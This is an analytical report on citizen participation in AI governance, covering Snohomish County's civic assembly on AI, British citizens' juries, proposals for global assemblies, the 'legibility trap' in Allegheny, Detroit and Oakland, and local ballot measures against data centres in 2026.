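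Picking 40 people out of 300 is hard when several quotas apply at once. In 2021 Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues published an algorithm for it in *Nature*. The software they compared it with filled seats one by one, each time drawing a volunteer from whichever group was hardest to fill, and started again if it could no longer meet the quotas. That software met the quotas but did not control each volunteer's chance of selection, which was close to zero for some.

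A two-seat panel shows how this happens. The quotas require one younger and one older member, and also one graduate and one non-graduate. Five people volunteer: two younger graduates (A and B), a younger non-graduate (C), an older graduate (D) and an older non-graduate (E). Only three panels meet the quotas: A with E, B with E, and C with D. If the software fills the older seat first, picking D or E with equal probability, C is selected half the time. A and B each have only a 25 per cent chance, because both can be paired only with E. A lottery that gives each of the three panels an equal chance would give every volunteer at least a one-third chance of selection.

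Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm looks for the equivalent lottery in a real assembly. Let *p*(*P*) be the probability of drawing panel *P*, where every *P* meets all the quotas. A volunteer *i* has the chance

πᵢ = Σ *p*(*P*), summing over every panel *P* that contains *i*.

The average of these chances is always 40/300, or about 13 per cent. The algorithm chooses the probabilities that make the smallest πᵢ as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. There are too many panels to list, so it starts with a few and keeps adding any that would improve the result. The organisers then draw one panel at random. By the time the paper appeared, they had used the algorithm for more than 40 assemblies. It makes the lottery fairer to the 300 volunteers but doesn't address the absence of the other 9,700 people.

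#### Evidence, voting and the reply

Members then hear from specialists and question them, usually over several weekends. Whoever picks the speakers has much power over the result. Facilitators split members into small groups, because people who won't speak to a room of 40 will often talk to three others. The groups draft proposals, comment on one another's drafts and vote.

Last, the public body responds to the assembly's recommendations. DemocracyNext cites a 2021 survey of France, Germany, Italy and the UK in which majorities of 55 to 71 per cent thought governments should have to carry out such recommendations. Governments rarely promise this. They more often promise to respond and give reasons, which gives the assembly weak influence at best.

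### Snohomish County's assembly

Snohomish County, in the Seattle metropolitan area, has more than 870,000 residents. Two of its councillors, the Republican Nate Nehring and the Democrat Jared Mead, had worked together on partisan division since the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. This drew the attention of Civic Genius, which runs assemblies as part of the non-profit National Civic League. According to *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald, the council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold an assembly.

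In late August, two public broadcasters, KNKX and Cascade PBS, reported that officials in the cities of Everett and Bellingham had used chatbots for speeches, policy documents and replies to residents. They later reported that at least one Bellingham employee had prompted an AI tool to steer its answers on a software contract away from one bidder. The city paid the winner $1 million more than the losing bid. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) quotes Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, as saying that the reporting "kicked off" the assembly on this subject. The council had already voted in July, so it may have agreed only to the method then and settled on the topic after the reports.

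#### Who took part

Five foundations paid for the Snohomish County assembly. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes how Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and used a tool called Panel to draw a representative sample from the replies. Staff also hand-delivered about 250 invitations to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address.

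Sources differ on how many residents took part. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice for a later discussion with organisers and members, gives 40, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* gives 29. *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article for local officials, explains that Civic Genius assembled 40 people, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 finished. New America's figure of more than 1,000 hours of collective work also fits 29 better, since 29 people working about 40 hours each would total 1,160 hours. The assembly lost more than a quarter of its members, most of them before it began. The quotas applied to the original 40, so the 29 who finished may have been less representative of the county.

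Members received $500 each, and the organisers provided childcare. The members included a social worker, a police officer in training, a retired engineer and a software engineer who used AI every day. Some did not know what a large language model was. Jessica Rhodes, who worked at an elementary school, came because she was "very against AI".

#### What they heard

On the first weekend, in early May 2026, members saw a list of the AI tools the county already had, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and Cora, which suggests questions to staff who answer emergency calls. One member asked why the members were there if the county was already using these tools.

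The speakers included academics from two Seattle universities, a former prime minister of Norway, a city councillor who also worked for Dell, and the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company involved in public procurement. The KNKX reporter who had written the original stories also took questions. The chief executive said that members wanted to know who is responsible for an algorithm's mistakes and what happens to their data when a supplier is sold, whereas government technology people usually ask about purchasing timetables. Those are good questions, though the remark appears in an article that Civic Marketplace supported.

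No county employee spoke, because the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department. Keeping staff away protected members from official pressure, but it also meant nobody could tell them, for example, how often emergency staff ignored Cora's suggestions.

On the second weekend, members acted out scenes such as a heart attack victim arguing with an automated phone operator, then pinned draft rules to the walls for comment. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15 per cent, while others wanted a limit of 5 per cent. A single limit is hard to defend because an error rate that is a nuisance in meeting summaries would be dangerous in directing emergency calls. The final recommendations link the frequency of audits to each system's risk.

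Some members changed their minds. Hillary Moralez had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to see uses for AI in services such as translation. The software engineer, Dhruv Raithatha, had joined to help the county get the most out of AI and left thinking more about its social effects.

#### The vote

On the weekend of 6 June, members voted anonymously on their phones. A recommendation needed 80 per cent support to pass, and members approved 35 of more than 50.

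| Support | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 100% | Use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem |
| Over 95% | Tell residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system |
| Over 95% | Have an employee check any algorithmic result that harms a resident, and offer an appeal |
| Over 95% | Audit systems at intervals that depend on their risk |
| At least 80% | Disclose the use of AI in replies to residents' emails |
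| At least 80% | Give residents legal recourse if their data leaks |
| At least 80% | Create an oversight board of outside experts, residents and county staff |
| 79% (failed) | Use AI to help employees, without replacing a whole department or type of job |

If all 29 voted, 79 per cent means 23 votes, one short of the number needed for the assembly to take a formal position on jobs, probably the most contentious matter it discussed. A high threshold stops a bare majority from speaking for everyone, but it favours proposals that hardly anyone opposes, much as the consensus score did in Anthropic's 2023 experiment. The final report describes recommendations that received between 50 and 80 per cent as having "broad support". KNKX counts several dozen of these, which is hard to reconcile with a total of just over 50.

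#### Data centres and the council's response

Several members wanted to spend more time on the environmental effects of data centres, and Rhodes called the facilitators "very dismissive" about this. Youngblood replied that they had to keep to the council's question and to what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators added them to the report as an appendix. This at least kept the objection on the record, which is a better outcome than the legibility trap would predict.

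But a county has some control over where companies build data centres. On 24 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Snohomish County Council passed *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026*, a moratorium on applications to build or expand data centres of 2 megawatts or more outside the county's cities. It lasts six months, until late December 2026, unless the council renews it. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*, describes it as time to establish permanent policies.

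There is no evidence that the assembly caused the moratorium. The council cited noise, the strain on land, water and energy, and proposals for data centres elsewhere in the region, but not the assembly. New America's later account doesn't connect the two either. The council might well have acted anyway, since voters across the country rejected data centres in ballot measures that November.

The council received the final report on 8 July, according to *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for more democracy. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported the council's recognition of the work five days later. Recognition doesn't commit the council to anything. Mead had told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation, but that it would be disappointing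 to "file them away".

By early December, the council did not seem to have announced that it would adopt any of the 35 proposals, although departments can change some practices without an ordinance. The Herald had expected the council to explain which proposals it would implement and why. According to National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, FIDE North America, an organisation that specialises in assemblies, was also due to produce an evaluation, but it does not seem to have appeared yet. So far, the members have been carefully consulted, but there is little sign that they have influenced decisions.

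### Two British juries and an official guide

In 2019, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked the much narrower question of whether people would accept a less accurate AI system if its decisions were easier to explain. The ICO was writing guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on how organisations should explain decisions they make with AI. Two citizens' juries of 18 people each, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, spent five days on the question.

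The jurors considered AI that diagnoses strokes, matches donated kidneys to patients, screens job applicants, or helps decide whether offenders should enter a rehabilitation programme. They generally put accuracy first in the two medical cases and explanation first in the other two. Under the final guidance, published in May 2020, organisations should consider the context when they decide what to explain.

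The jurors' influence was modest, though easier to trace than any influence in Snohomish County so far. The guidance helps organisations follow the law but isn't law itself. The ICO also held discussions with industry, and its staff might have reached the same conclusion about context without the juries.

The juries probably had more effect because the ICO needed an answer to their question for a document it was already drafting. Snohomish County's members, by contrast, gave 35 answers to a council that still had to turn them into rules. But a narrow question also lets whoever asks it decide what is open for discussion. The ICO framed its question on the assumption that employers and the justice system would use AI.

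### A global assembly to set the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a citizens' assembly to help slow the development of the most powerful AI models. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both governments and the leading AI companies. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first minister of digital affairs.

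On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace of AI development and promised outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, to the company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours, and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. Landemore and Tang argue that the race will continue anyway, because the companies and the US and Chinese governments all fear that their rivals will use a pause to get ahead.

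#### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang think this is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by breaking an agreement whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only if he doubts the others will stay.

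The two situations are easier to tell apart with numbers. Suppose a company with one rival values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, it expects 4*q* from slowing down and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing. Slowing down is better when *q* is more than two thirds. Trust is then the main problem, and a reliable way to monitor the rival could solve it. With five rivals, any one of which can ruin the outcome by racing, each has to be about 92 per cent likely to slow down, because 0.92⁵ is roughly two thirds.

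If the 3 were a 5, a lead over a slower rival would be worth more than a shared slowdown. Racing would then be better whatever the rival did, and the company would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang defend the 3 by arguing that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks the danger is small, or that a lead would decide a war, will choose the 5.

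The chief executives' statements are some evidence for a stag hunt, but they risk little by saying they would slow down if everybody else did. Watching rivals could still help in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since a company that catches another cheating can start racing again. The agreement would then depend on the threat of retaliation as well as on trust.

#### A witness that rivals would believe

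Landemore and Tang say that trust requires verification and a witness that all parties find credible. The promised evaluators could help with verification. But the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has limited reason to believe their reports, and a rival government has even less.

This criticism of the evaluators is convincing, though it is less clear that selection by lot would provide a better witness. A lottery would make the assembly hard to pack in advance, and most members would have no career in AI to protect. But officials in Beijing would also want to know who ran the lottery and who briefed the members, and officials in Washington would ask whether the Chinese members could speak freely.

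Assembly members could decide how much risk is acceptable and question evaluators who disagree, much as a trial jury does with expert witnesses. They couldn't discover a hidden training run, which is a job for inspectors. Critics will probably object first that ordinary people lack the expertise, but speed seems a more serious problem. Snohomish County took 11 months from the council's vote to the recommendations, and a company can release several models in that time. A global assembly would therefore have to be a standing body, with members serving fixed terms.

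An assembly also cannot enforce an agreement. If the stag hunt describes the situation correctly, it may not need to, because companies that trust one another want to keep the agreement. But a company close to a breakthrough may suddenly value a lead at 5, and then only a government could stop it.

Governments would therefore have to consent, let organisers invite their residents, and let inspectors into data centres. If 100 seats were allocated by population, India would get about 18, China 17 and the United States four. An American government seems very unlikely to restrain its companies on the advice of a body with four Americans. Giving extra seats to countries with leading AI companies might make their governments more willing to act, but it would make the assembly less representative of humanity.

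Recruiting a global assembly is easier than persuading governments to listen to it. In 2021, a global assembly of 100 people discussed climate change online and presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but governments were free to ignore it. An assembly on AI would probably be more useful for advising on the risk thresholds in an agreement between governments than as a substitute for one.

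### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

Another campaign wants to bring citizens into talks that governments already hold. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 for governments and others to exchange views, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. The campaign's interim secretariat is Connected by Data, a British group that organised a panel of 11 members of the public around the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Its *Citizens' Track on AI* calls for community assemblies and global deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". About 30 organisations support the campaign, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and Ugandan Women in AI.

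The campaign launched a white paper and took part in events in Geneva that July. It is unclear what the UN did with the campaign's proposals. On 31 July the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, with practical steps to support a citizens' track, which suggests that the first Dialogue had not established one. By September the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

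Even a formal citizens' track would have limited authority, because the Dialogue can't bind governments. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, and each country decides what to do next. A track could still bring in concerns that diplomats would otherwise miss, especially from countries with no large AI companies. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. If the campaign got governments to promise a written answer to each assembly's recommendations, that would be about as much as Snohomish County's assembly members were led to expect from their council.

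## Binding authority and the power to refuse

People have binding authority when they control a step that an institution must complete before it may act. A government's promise to answer an assembly in writing does not give the assembly this authority, because the government can still do whatever it likes after answering. Refusal means deciding that nobody will use the system at all.

People can have binding authority without being able to refuse. Suppose a city forbids its welfare office to buy a ranking tool until a panel of claimants has reported. The office must wait for the report, but it can still buy the tool if the panel advises against it. The claimants could refuse if the rule required their consent to the purchase. If it required their consent only to the data the tool uses, they could bargain hard over whether to include postcodes, but the office would already have decided to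 have a tool.

### Twenty-two documents from three places

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) ask why public agencies keep inviting people to participate and then deploy their systems largely unchanged. They argue that an agency has to show that it consulted people, so it records what they say in formats it can process, such as attendance counts, coded feedback and compliance reports. These formats can capture a request for a clearer privacy notice, but not the objection that the agency shouldn't be scoring poor families at all. That objection drops out of the record, and officials can still truthfully say that they consulted the community.

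The idea of the legibility trap draws on the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify the societies they govern in order to administer them. The trap can work even when officials act in good faith, and a law that requires consultation won't remove it if officials can satisfy the law with the same forms.

Pandey and Saxena looked for the trap in 22 documents about three American systems: eight on a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania; seven on facial recognition in Detroit; and seven on police surveillance in Oakland, California. Most are official papers such as contracts, evaluations and ordinances. The researchers coded each document in five categories, which they illustrate with a passage from Allegheny County's FAQ. The passage calls community engagement "a priority for the County throughout the project" and mentions six meetings.

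| Category | What the coders looked for | What they found in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Whether the document quotes people, paraphrases them, counts them or leaves them out | The county describes its own efforts, and no family or named person appears |
| Input language | Words for what people contributed | "Priority", and a number of meetings |
| Decision language | Words that justify the decision | None here, though other passages refer to accuracy |
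| Structural position | Where in the document the community appears | A prominent place |
| Absence markers | Claims people made elsewhere that the document omits | Anything that anyone said at the six meetings |

### Allegheny County's screening tool

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to score the family's risk, and a worker decides whether to send an investigator. The county introduced the tool in August 2016. It held a competitive tender, commissioned an ethical review and two evaluations, and described the process as a model of responsible governance.

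According to one of those evaluations, the county consulted agency staff and leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose records the tool uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents. When people at community meetings asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, presenters said it used only data the county already had. The ethical reviewers found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate predictive instrument. A parent might have objected that a county holds far more records on families who depend on public services than on families who can pay for private ones.

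Parents may have attended meetings even though the documents don't mention families. Families also gave their views in a 2019 study whose authors included Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who had helped develop the county's tool. Families were not uniformly hostile to such tools. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses. It is not obvious how families would have used a veto if the county had given them one in 2016.

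#### What the workers did with the scores

A separate study compared the tool's scores with workers' decisions. It found that the algorithm alone would have sent 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children for investigation, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers who had the scores but made their own decisions cut the gap to 9 points. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

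| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main result held on the corrected data, but the comparison between the tool and the workers changed. The tool alone was more accurate than the workers on the old data and slightly less accurate on the corrected data, so Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

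Workers narrowed the gap partly by discounting old records. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a worker explains that a parent's prison term ten years ago has no bearing on what is happening in the home today. Workers could refuse a particular score, which is the same power the nurses wanted over the hospital's triage model, but neither the workers nor the families could refuse the tool itself.

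The table's first row matters as much as the 20-point gap that critics of the tool often cite. Workers with the tool treated Black and white children at least as evenly as workers had without it. Stapleton and colleagues are wary of this comparison over time, because other things changed too. But a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which a journal accepted in May 2026, found that the tool's introduction reduced racial disparities in screening and in removals of children from their homes. (Vaithianathan is a co-author, so the study isn't a fully independent assessment.) *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, also found that giving workers access to a child protection algorithm reduced racial disparities, in this case in investigations of low-risk children.

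Refusing the tool might therefore have left Black families slightly worse off by this measure. That is a real drawback, and people who defend a right to refuse should accept that those who hold it will sometimes use it badly. But this doesn't settle the objection about poverty, because a tool could treat Black and white families identically and still send investigators to too many poor homes.

### Facial recognition in Detroit

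In 2017 Detroit's police department signed a contract for facial recognition software without public input or the city council's approval. It used the software with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. Civil rights groups campaigned against it for years, but in September 2020 the council voted to extend the contract.

At that meeting the organiser Tawana Petty said that Detroit was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. James Tate, a councillor who voted for the contract, replied in effect that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned a claim about racial injustice into one preference among several, which the others could then outweigh.

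This may be a fair reading of the debate, but it doesn't fit the legibility trap well. The cited source is a local radio station's report that quotes Petty directly. The demand reached the public record, the councillors heard it, and most of them disagreed. The campaigners lost because they didn't have the votes, so better minutes would not have changed the result.

In 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. The police can bypass this in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves, so they decide when the ordinance binds them. The council then gives its approval in closed session. Petty called this a "predictable slippery slope". Some exception is reasonable, since police searching for a kidnapped child shouldn't have to wait a month for a hearing. But the council could have set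 the definition and a time limit itself, and the same safeguards would suit Malawi's crisis-reporting system.

### Oakland's privacy commission

Oakland's rules also came out of a campaign, in which residents organised against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub planned for the city's port. In January 2016 the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission. Under a later ordinance, the council must approve any surveillance technology before the city acquires it. The council must consider the commission's recommendation, then determine that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that the plan safeguards civil liberties and civil rights. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed similar laws, which campaigners call Community Control Over Police Surveillance.

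The law requires the police to go through the commission's review, but the council can reject the commission's advice. Only the council can say no, and it has sometimes done so. In 2019 it banned city departments from using facial recognition, which Detroit's council kept.

The commission's nine members are volunteers with no full-time staff. If each gives five hours a month, together they have 45 hours, little more than one employee's working week, to examine everything the police want to buy or already use. In a 2021 lawsuit, a local group called Secure Justice alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. The commission can review a technology much less effectively if the police control the information about it.

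Pandey and Saxena call Oakland a "partial escape" from the trap and attribute it to four conditions:

- The law made it possible to say no before any particular project came up.
- The body that reviews projects is legally independent of the police.
- The institution has to justify the technology, so residents don't have to prove that it will do harm.
- The institution has to account for the technology every year.

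They compare the campaigners who won these rules to the trade unions behind the first Scandinavian projects, because both had power that the institution hadn't given them and couldn't take away.

### Is the trap real?

The four conditions are sensible, but three cases can't show which of them matter. Pandey and Saxena deliberately chose places that differ from one another, which is a good way to see how a mechanism might work. But Oakland has all four conditions and also had experienced organisers and legal expertise. A city with independent review but no annual reports would help separate these causes, and the other 24 jurisdictions probably include one.

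The coding depends heavily on judgement. Both researchers coded every document and settled disagreements by discussion, but they don't report how often they initially agreed. This is normal in interpretive research, as they argue, but readers have to trust their judgement about what a document leaves out. The problem is worst in Allegheny. The researchers planned to include one document from the community in each case, to compare what people said with what officials wrote down, but all eight Allegheny documents come from the county or from researchers who worked on or evaluated its tool. The claim that officials ignored families' objection to treating poverty as risk therefore rests on the 2019 study, which isn't among the 22 documents.

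A larger difficulty is that their treatment of Oakland makes the theory very hard to refute. The trap has worked if an agency ignores what people say, but if a law forces the agency to listen and it then withholds documents, the trap has only moved "from whether institutions will acknowledge community opposition to whether they will comply". Every remaining failure therefore counts as the trap in a new place, and it is hard to imagine a city with no such failures.

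Pandey and Saxena say they would change their minds if even one well-designed participatory project held an agency to account for a working AI system without any outside legal authority. But this tests whether outside authority is necessary, which is a different claim from the one about records. Even if someone found such a case, officials' summaries might still drop the most radical objections. If nobody ever finds one, the reason might be that agencies do as they please unless a law stops them, however good their records are.

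Comparing full recordings of meetings with their official summaries would directly test whether the trap exists. Suppose that in 50 recorded hearings people make 200 requests to adjust a system and 100 requests not to use it. If the summaries include 150 of the requests to adjust it (75 per cent) but only 30 of the requests not to use it (30 per cent), officials are disproportionately leaving out inconvenient input, and the trap is real. If the summaries include about 75 per cent of both and the agency still rejects every request not to use the system, the agency has adequate records of the objections but is unwilling to act on them. Detroit and Snohomish County's assembly look more like this second case.

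Pandey and Saxena also argue that repeatedly speaking to institutions that don't respond damages people's sense of themselves as political agents, which they call a harm in its own right. Their evidence is mainly one organiser's remark about being "beyond exhausted", though the claim is plausible.

An agency's own account of its consultation is poor evidence that participants had influence, because the agency chose what to count. People who want to be able to stop a system need the legal power to do so before the agency picks a supplier.

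### A ledger for participation

Rashid Mushkani, who compiled the atlas of participatory projects, starts from the same complaint and proposes better records as part of the solution. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a "participation ledger", a shared database that links each contribution to any changes it led to.

Suppose a city uses an image generator to show residents how a redesigned square might look, and a wheelchair user points out that the pictures never include a continuous step-free path. The ledger records the complaint, the terms on which the wheelchair user agreed to its use, and any payment. Engineers fix the fault and record the change. They also write a test, made up of prompts and a scoring guide, and run it on every later version. If an update brings the fault back, the test fails, and an authorised community representative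 can issue a "capability voucher" asking the city to stop using the generator for this purpose until it passes again. The wheelchair user may also earn credits whenever the test detects a fault. Because entries can't be removed without leaving a trace, officials would find it hard to alter the record.

None of the four urban AI projects that Mushkani examined fully documented which contributions had led to which changes, and only one stated what participants were paid.

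The voucher gives people a power to refuse only inside an organisation that has agreed to honour it. Mushkani says that the ledger is "not a legal instrument", that no public body has yet run one over time, and that organisations might concentrate on filling in the fields instead of sharing power. That last risk is the legibility trap. An objection such as "Don't use generated pictures to plan our square" can't be turned into a test the way a complaint about ramps can, because no version of the software could pass it.

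Even so, a ledger would show which contributions had led to no change, which a list of meetings hides. If only 40 of 300 contributions were linked to a change, anyone could read what the other 260 had asked for. Pandey and Saxena also call for better records, recommending that agencies publicly document demands not to deploy a system. Cities seem to need both a ledger and a law. Oakland has the law but lacks the documents, and a ledger would spare its nine volunteers much of the work of chasing them. A city with a ledger but no law could still ignore the contributions it recorded. To prevent this, it could write the tests into its purchasing contracts, so that a supplier whose update fails one doesn't get paid.

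### Refusal at the ballot box

American voters used a much blunter method, local ballot measures, on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models (reproduced in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Nearly all of them went against the industry. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures were citizens' initiatives and that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

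The data centre measures varied in strength. Voters approved 27 measures to restrict or oppose data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). The 27 included five complete bans, 12 partial bans, three six-month moratoriums and two statements of opposition (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Some questions in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory, so those votes were consultations, though turnout was very large (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In contrast, a Wisconsin community will now put every development costing more than $450 million to a vote, which gives residents a standing power to refuse that is stronger than any power Oakland's commission has.

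Harwood voters rejected a measure much like Oakland's ordinance by 325 to 105. It would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. It wouldn't have affected the data centre already on its way there, and the mayor argued that it would burden other businesses and cost too much for a small city. The result was an odd victory for the industry, because voters elsewhere readily approved outright bans, yet the only town to consider a careful review procedure turned it down. One vote of 430 people proves little, but a ban is easier to explain to voters than a review process.

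Groups aligned with the AI industry spent millions on candidates' races that year but achieved little, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

#### Votes that came too late

About 61 per cent of voters in the city of Oregon, Ohio, backed a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, and the developer Vantage dropped its plan within days, according to AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026). Few of the projects in earlier sections gave participants comparable influence.

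Trenton, also in Ohio, passed the same limit with about 80 per cent of the vote. The property company Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there, ten times the limit. It had held a zoning certificate since December 2025 and says it had spent more than $42 million. On 12 November it sued, arguing that a new rule can't cancel permits it had relied on. The city says it will defend the case. On the same day, the planning commission in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, approved a data centre 5–0 despite residents' opposition, because the developer had applied before the city tightened its rules in October. Giella's two examples support the first of Oakland's conditions, because a power to refuse that comes after the permit may lead to a lawsuit over compensation or have no effect.

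#### Sites and models

These votes only decide how local land is used. Residents of Trenton can keep a data centre out of Trenton, but they have no say over what a company trains elsewhere, what data it uses or how its chatbot treats a teenager. Most voters were worried about electricity bills, water, noise and the strain on local grids, and weren't trying to decide how companies develop or run AI. Many of them presumably use AI themselves, and data centres also serve online shopping and video.

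The votes could still affect AI indirectly if there are enough of them. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) reports that the market research firm Cleanview estimates about 40 per cent of the data centre capacity now pending in the United States is in states whose newly elected governors have promised to stop or pause construction. A shortage of computing power would slow the companies down, but it would slow a cancer researcher's model and a scam generator alike, so voters couldn't use it to direct how AI develops. Its one advantage over every panel and survey the companies have organised is that the companies can't decline to take part.

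#### Where the refused data centres go

The most common objection to local refusal is that it only moves the problem. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said after the election that investment would go "to other communities that have not shut themselves off". Kump thinks the investment is going mainly to places that can't refuse or can't afford to. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that exempts certified data centres from county and municipal rules, including zoning and noise limits. Meta is building a campus worth more than $50 billion in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that cities and suburbs had passed most of the bans while more of the new facilities were going to rural areas.

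Boulder City, Nevada, is the clearest case of a local refusal failing to stop a project. In May 2026 its planning commission voted six to one against a data centre on city land. Sheehan (2026), in *Boulder City Data Center Fight Shifts To Federal Land*, describes how the federal Bureau of Land Management approved the project in June on nearby public land, which the city doesn't control, and the developer then withdrew its request to the city. Environmental law may still stop the project, since KSBY reported on 2 December that an appeals board had found that federal regulators probably broke it (*First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules*, 2026).

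The objection that refusing a data center moves it to another town is weaker when that town is also free to refuse. Many people in Richland Parish want the campus, and treating every poor county that accepts one as a victim would be condescending. More states could copy West Virginia and take this choice away from local communities, though according to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), states are unlikely to override local opposition to such unpopular projects.

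The other objection is that a town bears the costs of a data centre while the benefits go to people everywhere, so it will refuse projects that are worth having. Suppose a data centre would cost a town's 10,000 residents $300 a year each in noise and higher bills, or $3 million in total, and would be worth $1 a year to each of ten million users elsewhere. The residents will vote no, and the country will be $7 million a year worse off. By the all-affected principle, the ten million users should arguably have had a vote too.

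But a town that can refuse a project can also bargain over it. If the company offers the town $5 million a year, each resident comes out $200 ahead, and the project can go forward to everyone's benefit. The company has a reason to make that offer only if the town can say no. A company can build without paying in a county that has lost control of its zoning, so every other town has to compete with those counties when it bargains. The power to refuse therefore works better when more places have it. Kump proposes minimum terms that would apply everywhere, such as requiring developers to pay for grid upgrades and banning secret deals with local officials. These terms would help, although Kump concedes that state rules are also how West Virginia's counties lost their say.

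A payment that satisfies most of a town may still be a bad deal for the 50 households next to the cooling fans. In a town-wide vote, those households could be outvoted by 10,000 people who can't hear the fans.

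## Obstacles: recruitment, pay, scale and upkeep

An organiser can find the 50 households beside a data centre's cooling fans by knocking on every door in the street. Claimants whom a ranking tool sends for investigation are harder to find, because they live all over the city, don't know one another and may never have heard of the tool. Someone has to find and pay them before they can have any influence. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model, their views also have to influence a system that serves millions of other people. The work then has to continue after its first grant ends.

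### Recruitment

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 participatory AI projects recruited participants. Researchers made the first contact in 24 projects and participants did in five, including one where workers were campaigning over wages set by an algorithm. The projects mostly recruited people who would use the system's output (24 projects) or who supplied or labelled its data (23). Only 14 recruited people the system would make decisions about.

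These counts describe a collection that the researchers built for variety. It includes ImageNet, for which crowd workers labelled pictures, so the high number of data workers partly reflects a broad definition of participation. A more informative finding is that in 20 of the 37 projects, the published accounts don't explain how the team recruited at least one of the groups involved. Readers therefore can't tell whether the "community members" in such a project answered a public advertisement or were friends of the project leader.

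To learn what the papers left out, Kim and colleagues approached ten researchers they already knew of and interviewed five. All five relied heavily on personal contacts. One researcher's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits without finding a partner. Another researcher pointed out that an unexpected offer of payment from an unfamiliar organisation can look like "weird marketing research". A third had left out a group of stakeholders because getting approval to include them might have added years to the study. This researcher regretted the decision and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

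Companies also have trouble recruiting people from some groups. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Emma Kallina and Jatinder Singh in which 70 per cent of the practitioners interviewed said their samples lacked inclusivity. Some groups were hard to identify or contact and had little incentive to take part.

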